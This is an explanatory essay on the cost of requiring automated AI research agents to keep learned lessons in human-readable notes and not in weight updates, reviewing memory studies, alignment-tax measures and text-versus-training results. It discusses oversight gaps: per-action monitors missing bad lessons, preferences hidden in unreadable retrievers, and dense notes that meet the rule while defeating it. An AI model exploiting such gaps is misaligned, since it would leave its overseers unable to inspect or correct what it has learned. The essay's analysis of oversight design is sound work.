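# The competitive cost of requiring automated AI researchers to keep their learned judgment in readable records

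## What the requirement asks and how its cost is counted

An automated researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets experiments with little human direction. Developers usually build one around a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, and give it tools for writing code and launching computations. The agent can keep what it learns from its results in written notes, which people can read, or in changes to the numbers inside the model, which people cannot read directly. A readability requirement allows only the notes. People could then inspect, edit and delete what the agent has learned, but it would lose any advantage of learning by changing the model. A developer that obeyed the rule might therefore fall behind one that did not.

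### Two places to store a lesson

Suppose an agent has run 200 experiments on making small language models train faster. Forty of them changed the learning-rate schedule, which sets the step size at each stage of training. Thirty-five of those looked like improvements at first but failed when the agent repeated them. An experienced person with that record would distrust the next gain from a schedule change and use the computing budget on something else. Research judgment is this learned ability to choose promising problems, methods and experiments.

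Research judgment can be measured, at least roughly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that tested whether Claude, Anthropic's AI model, could pick a better next step than the human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These scores compare Claude at two dates, so they do not isolate what an agent learns from its own experiments, which is the part that a readability requirement would govern.

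Our agent could write its lesson in a file: "Schedule changes: 35 of 40 gains vanished on repetition. Repeat before reporting." Before proposing experiment 201, it would retrieve the note and add it to the text the model reads. Readable memory is text like this, stored outside the model, that the agent consults and people can read and edit. The model itself is frozen, meaning that its weights (the numerical parameters set during training) do not change while it works. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), most language-model agents run on frozen models because continual retraining is costly and complex. The agent in that paper reads a relevant skill from a library, acts on it, and rewrites the library based on what happened.

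The other option is a weight update, which means training the model on data from the 200 experiments until it rarely proposes schedule changes. No file contains the lesson, and the agent doesn't need one because the tendency is now part of the model.

Write θ for the weights, M for the readable memory and D for a batch of new experience. The two update rules are then:

- Learning in weights: θ_new = U(θ_old, D). The agent needs no memory.
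- Learning in memory: M_new = W(M_old, D). The weights θ stay fixed.

The first rule follows the notation of *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), which compares eight ways of updating a language model, although that paper defines U broadly enough to include edits to a prompt. The second shortens the rule in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), where W appends new notes, summarises, removes duplicates, settles contradictions and sometimes deletes.

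A frozen model can still change its behaviour, since its next action depends on both θ and whatever it retrieves from M. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) attributes all of memory's influence to that retrieval step. This matters for oversight because if someone deletes the note about schedules and no copy survives elsewhere, experiment 201 goes ahead as though the lesson had never existed. Knowledge in weights cannot be deleted so simply, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as difficult to update selectively, combine and govern. The same review also lists its advantages, which a readability requirement puts at risk: fast operation without lookups, compact deployment and strong generalisation across tasks.

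One formula can hold both stores. In *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026), an agent draws its next action from

a ~ π(θ₀ + Δ), given (q, h, m)

where π is the agent's policy, q the task, h the working context, m the text memory, θ₀ the starting weights and Δ the change in weights since the work began. An agent that learns only through text is the special case in which Δ is always zero. A readability requirement is therefore a constraint on Δ.

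### Three strengths of the requirement

Another reason to constrain Δ, besides keeping lessons readable, is to protect the model's safety training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that this training is stored in the same weights that later learning alters. An agent that trains heavily on its own research could gradually lose the habits that made it safe, without anyone intending it.

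A stricter rule removes more of this risk. The **strict version** forbids all weight updates from the agent's own work, so Δ stays at zero. Applied consistently, it also keeps the logs of those 200 experiments out of the training data for the agent's successor, because training on them would put the lesson into the successor's weights. The developer may still train models on everything else.

Under the **audit-interval version**, the weights stay fixed between audits. The agent might work for a month, after which the developer trains the model on that month's experience and auditors test the result before work resumes. Every model in use has then passed a test, though its lessons may no longer exist in a form people can read. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on agents that keep learning after release, warns that evaluation at regular intervals would take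 a large amount of resources. It also distinguishes legible updates from inscrutable ones, and bounded updates from unbounded ones, where "unbounded" means that the agent may drift arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested. Audits at intervals guard against untested drift but do little to make updates legible.

The **reviewed-text version** is the weakest. It permits weight updates, but only from reviewed text. The agent writes down its lessons, a reviewer strikes out the false or dangerous ones, and the developer trains the model on the rest. A filter can then work on what the agent retained instead of on everything it saw, an advantage the same essay notes for text storage in general. But models sometimes generalise from harmless-looking data in ways that nobody predicted, and reading the notes will not reliably reveal this.

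This version must also specify what happens to the notes after training. *ENGRAM* (2026) proposes a method for moving an agent's experience into its weights, and focuses on when stored experience should enter training and when its external records can be removed. If a developer deletes the notes, the readable copy of the lesson is lost. To be useful, a reviewed-text rule would have to require developers to keep them.

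All three versions need a definition of "weight update", and some existing systems are hard to classify. Several agents keep their memories as text but train a separate component to choose among them. One example is MemRL, which learns from feedback which memories are useful to retrieve. *ENGRAM* cites it and does not classify training such a controller as updating the acting model. This creates a loophole, because an auditor could inspect all the notes while the agent's real preferences among them were stored in a retriever that nobody can read. Small trained add-ons to a frozen model raise the same problem, and a serious rule would have to cover both.

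Test-time training, which updates a model's weights while it works on a problem, is a harder case. One of the methods in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* resets the weights after each input, so nothing from experiment 200 reaches experiment 201. The strict version forbids this too, though the safety case for forbidding it is weaker.

A companion essay, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, predicts that AI systems will store memories in both text and weights, because each holds some memories more efficiently. If that is right, the strict version of the requirement will reduce competitiveness the most, with the greatest losses on lessons that are hard to put into words.

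### Why the question is now practical

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that the company's own Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI. The share of work that Claude led had been below 1% in February. By August, over 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and none of it was fully autonomous.

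The estimate concerns who leads the work. It shows the scale on which Claude could learn from that work, but not how much Claude retains from one task to the next, or where. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) adds that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that a monitoring system screened every action before an agent carried it out. Such screening can catch a bad action, but it is much less suited to catching a bad lesson, which may shape thousands of individually harmless choices about what to try next.

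### What counts as a cost

Researchers call any extra cost of making an AI system safe, compared with building it without that care, an alignment tax. The legibility tax is the part that comes from a readability requirement: the performance, compute or time that a developer loses by obeying it. (The phrase has an older use, for the accuracy a model gives up when its developers train it to produce answers that others can check.)

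Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates three costs. Leike had worked on aligning OpenAI's early GPT models, and the examples come from there.

- A performance tax is a loss of ability. If the unaligned model scores Z on some task and the aligned one scores Z′, with Z′ lower than Z, the difference is the tax.
- A development tax is the effort and money that alignment takes, including researchers' time, compute and payment for human feedback. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, was 5 to 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3.
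- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. For GPT-3 this took about nine months, and later about three, once the team could reuse its tools.

The three versions of the readability requirement would affect different items on this list. The main risk of the strict version is lower performance. The version with periodic audits adds waiting time, and the version with reviewed text adds reviewers' salaries. A comparison of benchmark scores alone would make the two weaker versions seem to impose almost no burden.

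Leike also argues that performance taxes matter less when an AI system is doing alignment research, because the system is not competing for customers. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax raises the total only to 11%. This argument only partly applies here, because automated researchers also work on making models more capable. Reuters reports that safety work at Anthropic took about 6% of the compute for AI research in a sample week in July, and 12% of the compute for research that AI itself carried out. Those figures are conservative, because the company counted work that served both aims equally as capability work. Even so, most of what Anthropic's automated researchers do is not the kind of work Leike's argument covers.

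Leike compares a model with the version the same developer could have built without alignment. Competitors care about how it compares with rival systems. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020), written for the research organisation AI Impacts, distinguishes three such comparisons. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks as well as rival systems, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if it arrives no later. A developer with a large lead could accept a heavy alignment tax and remain competitive in all three senses, and if the tax applied to every developer, their relative positions might not change.

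Which sense matters most depends on the kind of competition. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the first system to pass some threshold improves so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage. A project that takes 100 days longer loses even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. In another scenario, AI agents take over the economy gradually over several decades, and the date matters much less than performance and cost.

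### Two measures of the legibility tax

Let P_free(C) be the performance of the best agent a developer can build with compute C when the agent may use both notes and weight updates, and let P_text(C) be the performance of the best agent that obeys the strict version of the requirement. The tax then has two natural measures.

- Performance lost at equal compute: (P_free(C) − P_text(C)) / P_free(C).
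- Extra compute for equal performance: C′/C − 1, where C′ is the compute at which P_text(C′) = P_free(C).

The second measure adapts a proposal by Leike, which converts lost performance into the extra compute a model needs at run time to recover it. If the aligned model must make two attempts at every task and keep the better one to recover the loss, the tax is 100%.

The same agents can look very different under the two measures. In the invented figures below, performance is the number of useful research findings, and compute is in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip used for an hour).

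| Compute (GPU-hours) | Findings, notes and weight updates | Findings, notes only |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 36 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 45 |
| 1,600 | 58 | 50 |

With 1,000 GPU-hours, the notes-only agent makes 45 findings, compared with 50 for an agent without the requirement, a performance tax of 10%. It needs 1,600 GPU-hours to reach 50, a compute tax of 60%. The two figures differ because returns diminish, so the last five findings take far more compute than the first five. Advocates of the rule will be tempted to quote the 10% and opponents the 60%, and both figures are correct. The performance tax is the more suitable measure for a developer with a fixed supply of chips, and the compute tax for one that can buy more.

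Either loss can delay the next AI system, because an automated researcher's output feeds into it. A laboratory that needs all 50 findings and cannot add chips would take eight months to finish a programme planned for five. A delay of the same length also loses more progress as development speeds up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports an independent group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. At that pace, a month's delay loses about as much progress as two months would have produced a year earlier.

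By these definitions the tax cannot fall below zero, because a developer that is free to use weight updates is also free to ignore them. Experiments often use a different baseline. They compare an agent that learns only in text with one that learns only in weights, so the text agent can do better. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tests its eight methods separately, with the same compute budget for each on a given benchmark. If text does better in such a test, that shows the particular weight method was poor for that task, and a developer could respond by combining the two.

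Performance must also be defined. Scores on tasks that an agent has already practised are a poor guide to research judgment, which is valuable for choosing the next experiment. The same study uses a more suitable measure called forward transfer. This is a model's accuracy on each new stage of work before any training on that stage, minus the original model's accuracy, averaged across stages. For our agent, it would measure how much the first 200 experiments improve the choice of the 201st.

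If the notes-only agent levels off at 48 findings, no amount of compute will bring it to 50, so the compute tax has no finite value, even though the loss at 1,000 GPU-hours is still 10%. Whether this happens depends on how much of what the agent learns from experiments can be written down.

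## How agents learn through written records and where the lessons degrade

An agent that keeps what it learns in readable memory repeats a cycle. It attempts a task, extracts a lesson, consolidates it with earlier lessons into fewer, more general ones, retrieves those that seem relevant to the next task, and acts on them. A lesson can go wrong at any of these steps, but in experiments so far, most of the damage has occurred during extraction and consolidation.

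### One lesson through the loop

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, give a general formula for the part of the cycle that produces the notes:

π = φ_V( { E(x, t, y) : t ~ LLM(x, π⁻), (x, y) ~ D } : π⁻ ~ Π )

It opens up the update rule W from the previous section. Here π stands for the notes themselves, the text that the model will read before its next task, and "~" means "drawn from". The other symbols are:

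- D is a collection of practice cases. Each case pairs a task x with its correct answer or outcome y.
- Π is the pool of candidate notes, and π⁻ is the version the agent works with on this attempt. In the simplest systems the pool holds only the latest version.
- t is the trajectory, a full record of what the model did when it attempted x with π⁻ in front of it. It is a random draw because the same model may act differently next time.
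- E is extraction, which turns the task, the attempt and the outcome into a lesson.
- V scores a set of notes by how well the model performs with them, and φ is consolidation, which uses those scores to turn the lessons into new notes.

In experiment 41 of 200, the agent from the previous section lengthens the warm-up, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises, and the model's error falls by 1.2%. The code, the logs and the agent's reasoning make up t. The agent then repeats the run from three new random starting points and the gain vanishes, which is the outcome y. Extraction turns this into a note: "Longer warm-up: 1.2% gain once, none in three repeats. Batch size 256." After 40 notes like this one, consolidation merges them into the line quoted earlier: "Schedule changes: 35 of 40 gains vanished on repetition. Repeat before reporting."

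Before experiment 201, the agent searches its notes. A search for "momentum" may miss a warning filed under "learning-rate schedule", even though the same warning applies. If the search finds the note, the model still has to judge whether it applies to the new experiment.

The merged note is short and true, but it omits the batch sizes recorded in the 40 separate notes. Suppose that all five gains that lasted came from runs with large batches. If the agent later shortens the merged note to "Schedule changes don't help", it will miss a real improvement the next time it trains with large batches.

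### How often extracted lessons help

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested whether this loop beats much simpler ways of using a model. They compared three methods in which the model writes its own notes with two baselines that involve no note-taking. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions after reflecting on failures. TF-GRPO compares several attempts at the same task and keeps a pool of lessons. ACE maintains a playbook of short entries and counts how often each has helped. One baseline asked the model to reason step by step, and the other showed it three of its own successful attempts. The researchers ran all five on three small models of about 8 billion parameters and five kinds of task, for 15 settings in total.

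The best note-writing method beat the better baseline by more than one point in 7 of the 15 settings, and the difference was statistically significant in 5. These counts slightly favor the notes, because they compare the best of three methods, chosen after the fact, with the best of two baselines. The gains from notes were also much larger in training than on new cases. With the model Qwen3-8B, ACE gained more than 20 points at following complex instructions on the validation cases that the researchers used to select the notes, but 0.6 points on fresh test cases.

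Gains tended to be larger when the failures were more alike. The researchers had a model describe the cause of each failed attempt and then calculated a diversity score, roughly the number of distinct kinds of failure. Across settings, the score had a correlation of −0.5 with the gains. The most uniform failures and the largest improvement, 12.9 points, both came from a task built on a single template, in which the model reads a list of names and must say which one stands between two others. The lessons hardly became less varied as training went on, so the models were not finding common principles behind them.

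This is discouraging for automated research, where a bug may explain one result, a lucky random start another and a wrong idea a third. The correlation is only moderate, though, and was not significant for ACE alone. Zhang, Xu and colleagues conjecture that ACE is less sensitive to variety because it adds entries, while the other two methods rewrite or merge them.

Some of the successes had little to do with judgment. On a question-answering test that required an exact match, one model had been burying correct answers in long sentences. Its score rose after its notes included an instruction to be brief. The gains shrank substantially when another model extracted the final answer regardless of format. "Answer briefly" is among the easiest lessons to write down and apply, so it is a poor guide to whether notes can teach an agent which experiment to run next.

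A further comparison isolated the effect of extracting lessons from attempts. On the list-of-names task, Qwen3-8B scored 46% when given its own successful attempts in full, but only 32% when given a random sample of the extracted lessons. In mathematics, the Ministral model scored 87% with extracted lessons and 68% with full attempts. But it scored 87.5% with neither, so the lessons' advantage over full attempts came mainly from leaving out long, distracting examples.

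Larger models did not reliably fix the problem. The researchers repeated some tests on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, and on five successive generations of Qwen models of similar size, and found no consistent trend in the benefit from notes. All of these models are well behind the current frontier, so the result may not apply to the best agents.

### What repeated rewriting does to good notes

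In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave the agent correct solutions to learn from, so that bad experience could not explain bad notes. They selected 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. GPT-5.4 had already solved all 19 without memory, and they had it build notes from the correct solutions to those same puzzles.

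When the model wrote its notes in one pass over all 19 solutions, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the notes. When it updated them after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. It had become unable to solve about nine puzzles that it could solve with no notes at all. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the body shows that this is roughly the accuracy.)

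Testing a model only on puzzles it has just solved overstates its normal ability, so a repeat of the test on a larger set gives a more cautious estimate. The repeat used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least once in ten runs without memory. Its average success rate was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round of note-taking and 38.5% after ten rounds.

The change in the first round was larger than the average suggests. The agent now failed a third of the puzzles in all ten runs, but solved the rest about 83% of the time. The notes had made it more reliable on some puzzles and unable to solve others. An automated researcher with notes like these might run familiar kinds of experiment very well but never try an unfamiliar kind that would work.

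Stronger agents with more freedom showed a similar pattern. Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave a general-purpose coding agent full control over its memory, so it could inspect, revise and delete entries. They ran it on four recent models for 400 steps.

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Peak with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
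| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved before they declined. Claude Sonnet 5 kept part of its gain, GLM 5.2 lost all of it, and the other two ended up worse than they had been without memory. The peaks matter too, because a developer that saves old versions of the notes and tests them regularly could go back to the best one. Long inputs did not cause the decline, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens (word fragments) changed accuracy by fewer than four points.

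The study traces the damage to three mistakes, and our schedule note could suffer from all of them. First, the agent may group unlike cases together, such as failed schedule changes and failed changes to the training data. When the researchers forced the model to consolidate every eight examples, it often merged different types of puzzle. Left to itself, it collected clean examples of all six types, but this took 568 examples. Second, the agent may drop the conditions under which a lesson holds, as happened with the batch sizes. In a simulated household, lessons about moving objects misled the agent on tasks where it had to clean the object first. Third, if the agent's recent experience is all of one kind, its notes may fit only that kind. Notes from one family of puzzles still worked on exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

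The researchers removed components of the update one at a time to find out which did the harm. Accuracy was 43.2% with ordinary consolidation, 50.0% when the model could add notes but not edit old ones, and 70.0% when it also could not see the old notes while writing new ones. Keeping the raw records without consolidation gave 76.6%. The paper calls editing in place the most damaging single step, but forbidding edits recovered only about 7 points, while hiding the old notes recovered another 20. Mistakes in existing notes therefore seem to spread mostly by influencing the new ones.

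Raw records did well elsewhere too. In the simulated household, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 54% of tasks without memory, 90% with full logs of past attempts, and between 58% and 85% with lessons distilled from those logs. Raw records weren't always best, and one model, for example, did best with ACE's playbook on a test involving everyday apps. In the puzzle environment, agents that could choose whether to consolidate their records mostly kept them raw, and were twice as accurate as agents forced to consolidate.

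A readability requirement allows an agent to keep its raw records, so the legibility tax need not include all the damage from rewriting. A developer can avoid much of that damage by storing full logs and rarely consolidating them, but the agent must then read far more text, which uses more compute. Zhang, Lin and colleagues do not consider this a permanent solution, because the logs grow without limit.

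People can also repair readable notes. In a simulated shop, one entry led the agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now". After the researchers deleted that entry, the success rate rose.

### Where written lessons have worked

The strongest case for notes comes from *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), which tested agents on 97 simulated customer service tasks at a bank. In each task, the agent talked with a customer played by another model and had to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. Each agent attempted every task four times, in a new conversation each time, and its model stayed frozen throughout.

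With document search but no memory, Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. When it received only a success or failure result after each conversation and wrote its own lesson from that, its success rate rose to 10.3%. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, the rate reached 17.0%, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory. The success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, rose from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections.

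Strict rules may explain why notes helped the banking agent but harmed the puzzle-solver. The banking agent wrote only after a conversation had ended, and produced one lesson per conversation in the form "WHEN this happens, THEN do that", with important values copied exactly. If it had failed and did not know the right answer, it could record only what to avoid. It could not weaken a rule that a correction had confirmed. It also searched for relevant notes, while the puzzle-solver read its whole memory at once. These precautions address the mistakes that Zhang, Lin and colleagues found, but neither study tested each one separately. The banking agents also made far fewer passes over the same material. The puzzle-solving agents had improved at first too, so the banking agents' notes might have become harmful with more passes.

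The study offers only limited evidence about research judgment, because corrections produced most of the gain and nobody can tell an automated researcher the correct next experiment. The version in which the agent learns only whether it succeeded is closer to research, and it solved just 5 of the 84 hard tasks.

The lessons also did not carry over from one task to another. The agent attempted every task once before attempting any a second time, so it began later tasks with a memory full of lessons from earlier ones. Yet its first attempts succeeded no more often than without memory. Forward transfer, which the previous section proposed as the more suitable test of research judgment, was close to zero. Tablan and colleagues suggest that this reflects the benchmark, where each task depends on its own rule. They work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition only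 once.

Notes written by one model can help another. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts with notes written by Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 17.0% with its own. Claude also improved, to 31.4%, with notes from the much weaker Mistral. Any model that reads the language can use a note, whereas a weight update fits the model it was made for. A developer that replaces its models every few months would therefore keep the value of its notes, which offsets part of the legibility tax.

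### The argument that text has a ceiling

Better note-taking could repair most of the losses described so far. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, argue that under certain conditions a gap would remain however well the agent kept its records. They draw on research showing that physics novices sort problems by surface features, such as whether they involve an inclined plane, while experts sort them by principle, such as conservation of energy. An agent that retrieves past cases finds them by similarity, as a novice would. On this view, training can build the principle into the model, which then applies it to cases unlike any in its records.

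They turn part of this into a theorem. Suppose a field has k basic concepts and each task combines two of them, so that there are N = k(k − 1)/2 possible pairs. The agent has stored the answers for n pairs and gets all of those right. On any other pair, the frozen model reads some stored examples and reasons from them, with an accuracy of at most ᾱ. Its overall accuracy is then at most

n/N + (1 − n/N) · ᾱ

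To reach a target accuracy of 1 − δ, where δ is the error rate we will tolerate, the agent must store at least

n = N · (1 − δ − ᾱ) / (1 − ᾱ)

examples. With 100 training techniques there are 4,950 pairs. If the model gets half of the unseen pairs right and we want 90% accuracy overall, the agent needs 3,960 stored results. A learner that discovers the rule behind the combinations needs a number of examples that depends on how complex the rule is, and not on the number of concepts. Because N grows with the square of k, the gap between the two widens as the field grows.

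The clearest example is arithmetic with a secret constant. Combining a and b gives (a × b + c) mod p, the remainder when a × b + c is divided by a known prime p, and c is unknown. If p is 101 and combining 7 and 12 gives 95, then c must be 11. A learner that knows the form of the rule can therefore answer every other pair after seeing one example, while an agent that only looks up similar pairs would need thousands of examples.

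The same example shows how much the theorem depends on its assumption about ᾱ. An agent that works out the constant can write "c = 11" in its notes, and a frozen model with a calculator can then apply the rule to any pair. Its accuracy on unseen pairs is close to 100%, so the theorem no longer applies. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that rules stored as text can generalise perfectly, and they limit the theorem to cases where the model's accuracy with its notes is below the target.

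The proof shows that if a frozen model stays below the target on new combinations whatever it reads, it must store a number of cases that grows with the square of the number of concepts. It does not establish whether frozen models are limited in this way when they do research, which is an empirical question. The comparison also assumes that the learner with weight updates is suited to the rule, and training a large language model on a few hundred experiments may not produce such a learner. Xu and colleagues have not tested this on frontier models with equal compute, but they say their claim would be refuted in a given field if a frozen agent consistently matched an agent with weight updates on new combinations, given the same experience and resources.

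If its notes are taken away, a frozen model is no more capable on its last day than on its first. This is true by definition, and it is part of the purpose of a readability requirement.

### Whether notes can teach a new concept

Steven Byrnes claims more broadly, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* and the discussion beneath it, that real understanding has to be in the weights and that no amount of text given to a frozen model can replace it. He imagines a language model trained on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the books do not cover or develop the subject further.

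A language model produces one token at a time, and for each token it passes the whole text through a fixed number of layers. To understand eigenvectors, one must first understand matrix multiplication, and before that matrices. Byrnes argues that a model new to linear algebra would have to rebuild this whole chain of concepts within a single pass, and that it does not have enough layers to do so. Writing notes does not help, because on the next pass the model understands the notes no better than it understood the textbook. A human student's brain changes as she studies the same books, so after some weeks she begins to understand them.

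A commenter whom others call Alex replies that the limit applies only to a single pass, not to a long series of passes. The model can write down whatever it works out in its last layers, and its first layers can read this on the next pass. With suitable training, a model might learn to write explanations that it can absorb quickly, though Alex agrees that current models are bad at this. Byrnes answers that such an explanation would only be a better textbook, and that no textbook can explain eigenvectors in one pass to a reader who has never seen a matrix.

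The disagreement is therefore about whether any text could help a frozen model grasp a truly new concept fast enough to use it. Neither side has proved its answer, and Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment. Byrnes offers indirect evidence, for example that companies spend large sums on training data and that models struggle with unusual private codebases. Such observations date quickly and have other explanations.

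Byrnes also doubts that language models could invent useful new concepts and then train them into their own weights. If he is right, weight updates of the kinds now available would not produce open-ended learning either, so a developer that gave them up would not lose that ability. The legibility tax would arise later, when someone invented the learning algorithm that Byrnes expects eventually. A readability requirement might then become a much greater competitive disadvantage within a short time.

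Automated researchers may not need learning of this depth. Alex argues that AI research already has well-developed concepts, which models know from their original training, and that many improvements require very little that is new. In our lesson about schedule changes, for example, every term is familiar, and the agent only had to learn how often a certain kind of result holds up. This reply is also conjecture, but it depends on much weaker assumptions. It would be wrong if progress came to depend on ideas far from the training data.

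The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* takes the reply further and argues that notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. The agent would keep a short list of facts always in view and detailed documentation to consult when needed. Each new model would have better general ability and would inherit the notes. The essay argues that current notes are weak because they are hard to write: a model must work out what it knows that a fresh copy of itself would not, and predict how that copy will react to each sentence.

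Its proposed remedy is to train models in note-taking. After a task, the model writes notes, and fresh copies attempt other tasks with those notes in view. Most of these tasks would be similar to the original, but some would be unrelated so that the model also learns when to ignore a note. The reward depends on how well all the copies do, minus a penalty for the length of the notes. No one has tested this scheme. The strict version of the readability requirement would permit it if the practice tasks did not come from the agent's own research. But according to the essay, the length penalty could push models towards dense notes that people find hard to read. Such notes would comply with the requirement but defeat its purpose.

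### Lost in writing, or only costly to write

An agent with frozen weights gains no tacit skill from its own experiments, so it has none to lose when it puts its lessons into words. An experienced human researcher, by contrast, may distrust a result without being able to explain why. Everything the agent has gained from its experiments is in its logs and notes, but it is unclear whether it can learn as much by reading them as it would have by training on them.

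The evidence suggests that written records can preserve lessons that use familiar concepts, but that this takes extra work. When consolidation destroyed useful information in the puzzle study, the raw records still contained it, and agents that read them recovered most of their performance. Keeping the batch size in the note on schedules would have taken three more words, but the writer would have had to know that it would matter later. The alternative is to store and reread everything.

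Patterns spread thinly over thousands of experiments are harder to capture in written records. Training could absorb them as many small shifts in what the model tends to propose, even if no single log shows the pattern and no reader would notice it. A frozen agent can analyse its logs with code and write down the statistics, which works well for a simple count such as "35 of 40". For a pattern that involves hundreds of weak clues at once, the agent might have to fit a predictive model to the logs and consult its output. The file would then store the lesson as numbers that no one can interpret, and it would have to be treated under the rule like any other weight update.

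## Research results with learning in text and learning in weights

Several research groups have compared agents that learn through text with agents that learn through weight updates. Those learning through text have done well, and on some mathematical problems they beat trained agents while using far less compute. But in two other studies, an agent did better when its developers trained the part that decides what to try next, which is the part closest to research judgment.

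### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a model on its own attempts. The model tries a task, a program scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular version for language models, the model makes several attempts from the same starting point. If attempt i earns the reward R_i, its advantage is

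A_i = (R_i − R̄) / σ

where R̄ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

GRPO reduces each attempt to a single number. If the agent's code fails to compile, the reward is zero whatever the reason, although a person would read the error message and fix the bug. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that also learns from such messages. It leaves the weights frozen and improves the prompt, the instructions that the model reads before each task. GEPA runs one prompt from a pool on a small batch of tasks. A language model then reads the full record of those attempts, including scores and error messages, and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on the same batch, GEPA adds it to the pool and tests it on a larger set.

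GEPA finds the prompts that do best on each test task and favours those that lead on many tasks, so it does not always continue from the prompt with the best average. A prompt with a mediocre average can survive because it is the best at one awkward kind of problem, and later prompts can reuse what it contains.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The tasks included mathematics, following instructions, and answering questions that require several documents. GRPO trained on 24,000 attempts, while GEPA used as few as one thirty-fifth of that number, or about 700. GEPA scored 6% higher on average and up to 20% higher.

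Needing fewer attempts would be valuable in automated research, where one attempt may be a training run that takes hours. But none of the six tasks was a research task, and GRPO might have caught up with more practice, since other projects have used hundreds of thousands of attempts. GEPA was also one of the three note-writing methods that Zhang, Xu and colleagues later compared with simple prompting and found unreliable.

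### Training a model on the problem it is solving

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for weight updates in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. Their method, TTT-Discover, applies test-time training to one scientific problem at a time, using the model's own attempts as training data. They argue that a frozen model with a file of past attempts is like a student who never absorbs the ideas behind an assignment.

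Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward. A scientist looking for a record-breaking solution needs only one success and does not mind thousands of failures, so TTT-Discover maximises a different quantity:

J(θ) = E_s [ log E_a [ exp(β · R(s, a)) ] ]

Here s is an earlier solution the model starts from, a is the model's attempt to improve on it, R is the reward, E means "average over", and β sets how strongly training favours the best attempts.

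Suppose a safe approach always gets a reward of 0.5, while a risky one gets 0.9 one time in ten and 0.3 otherwise. The risky approach averages only 0.36, so ordinary reinforcement learning would train the model to avoid it. With β = 10, the logarithm in the formula is 5.0 for the safe approach and 6.7 for the risky one, so training shifts the model towards the risky approach. With β = 1, the values are 0.50 and 0.38, so training favors the safe approach. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found no single value of β that worked well on every task, so their method adjusts it for each starting solution.

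TTT-Discover also keeps an archive of earlier solutions and chooses which of them to develop further. It gives each solution s the score

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

and starts from those with the highest scores. Q(s) is the best reward that any attempt starting from s has earned. P(s) is larger for solutions that rank high in the archive, n(s) counts how often the search has already built on s or its descendants, T is the total number of such expansions, and c is a constant. The first term favours solutions that have already led somewhere good. The second favours promising ones that the search has neglected.

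A TTT-Discover run with the open model gpt-oss-120b consisted of 50 rounds of 512 attempts and cost about $500. One of the problems was Erdős's minimum overlap problem, which is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no single difference between members of the two groups occurs too often. TTT-Discover lowered the best known upper bound to 0.380876. The best human bound was 0.380927, and the best from AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches with frozen models, was 0.380924. TTT-Discover also wrote a GPU kernel, a low-level program for an AI chip, that ran in 1,161 microseconds on an Nvidia H100, compared with 1,371 for the fastest human entry in a past competition. Its bound on another mathematical problem, 0.959, fell short of AlphaEvolve's 0.961, and it did not beat the best human entry in a second kernel competition.

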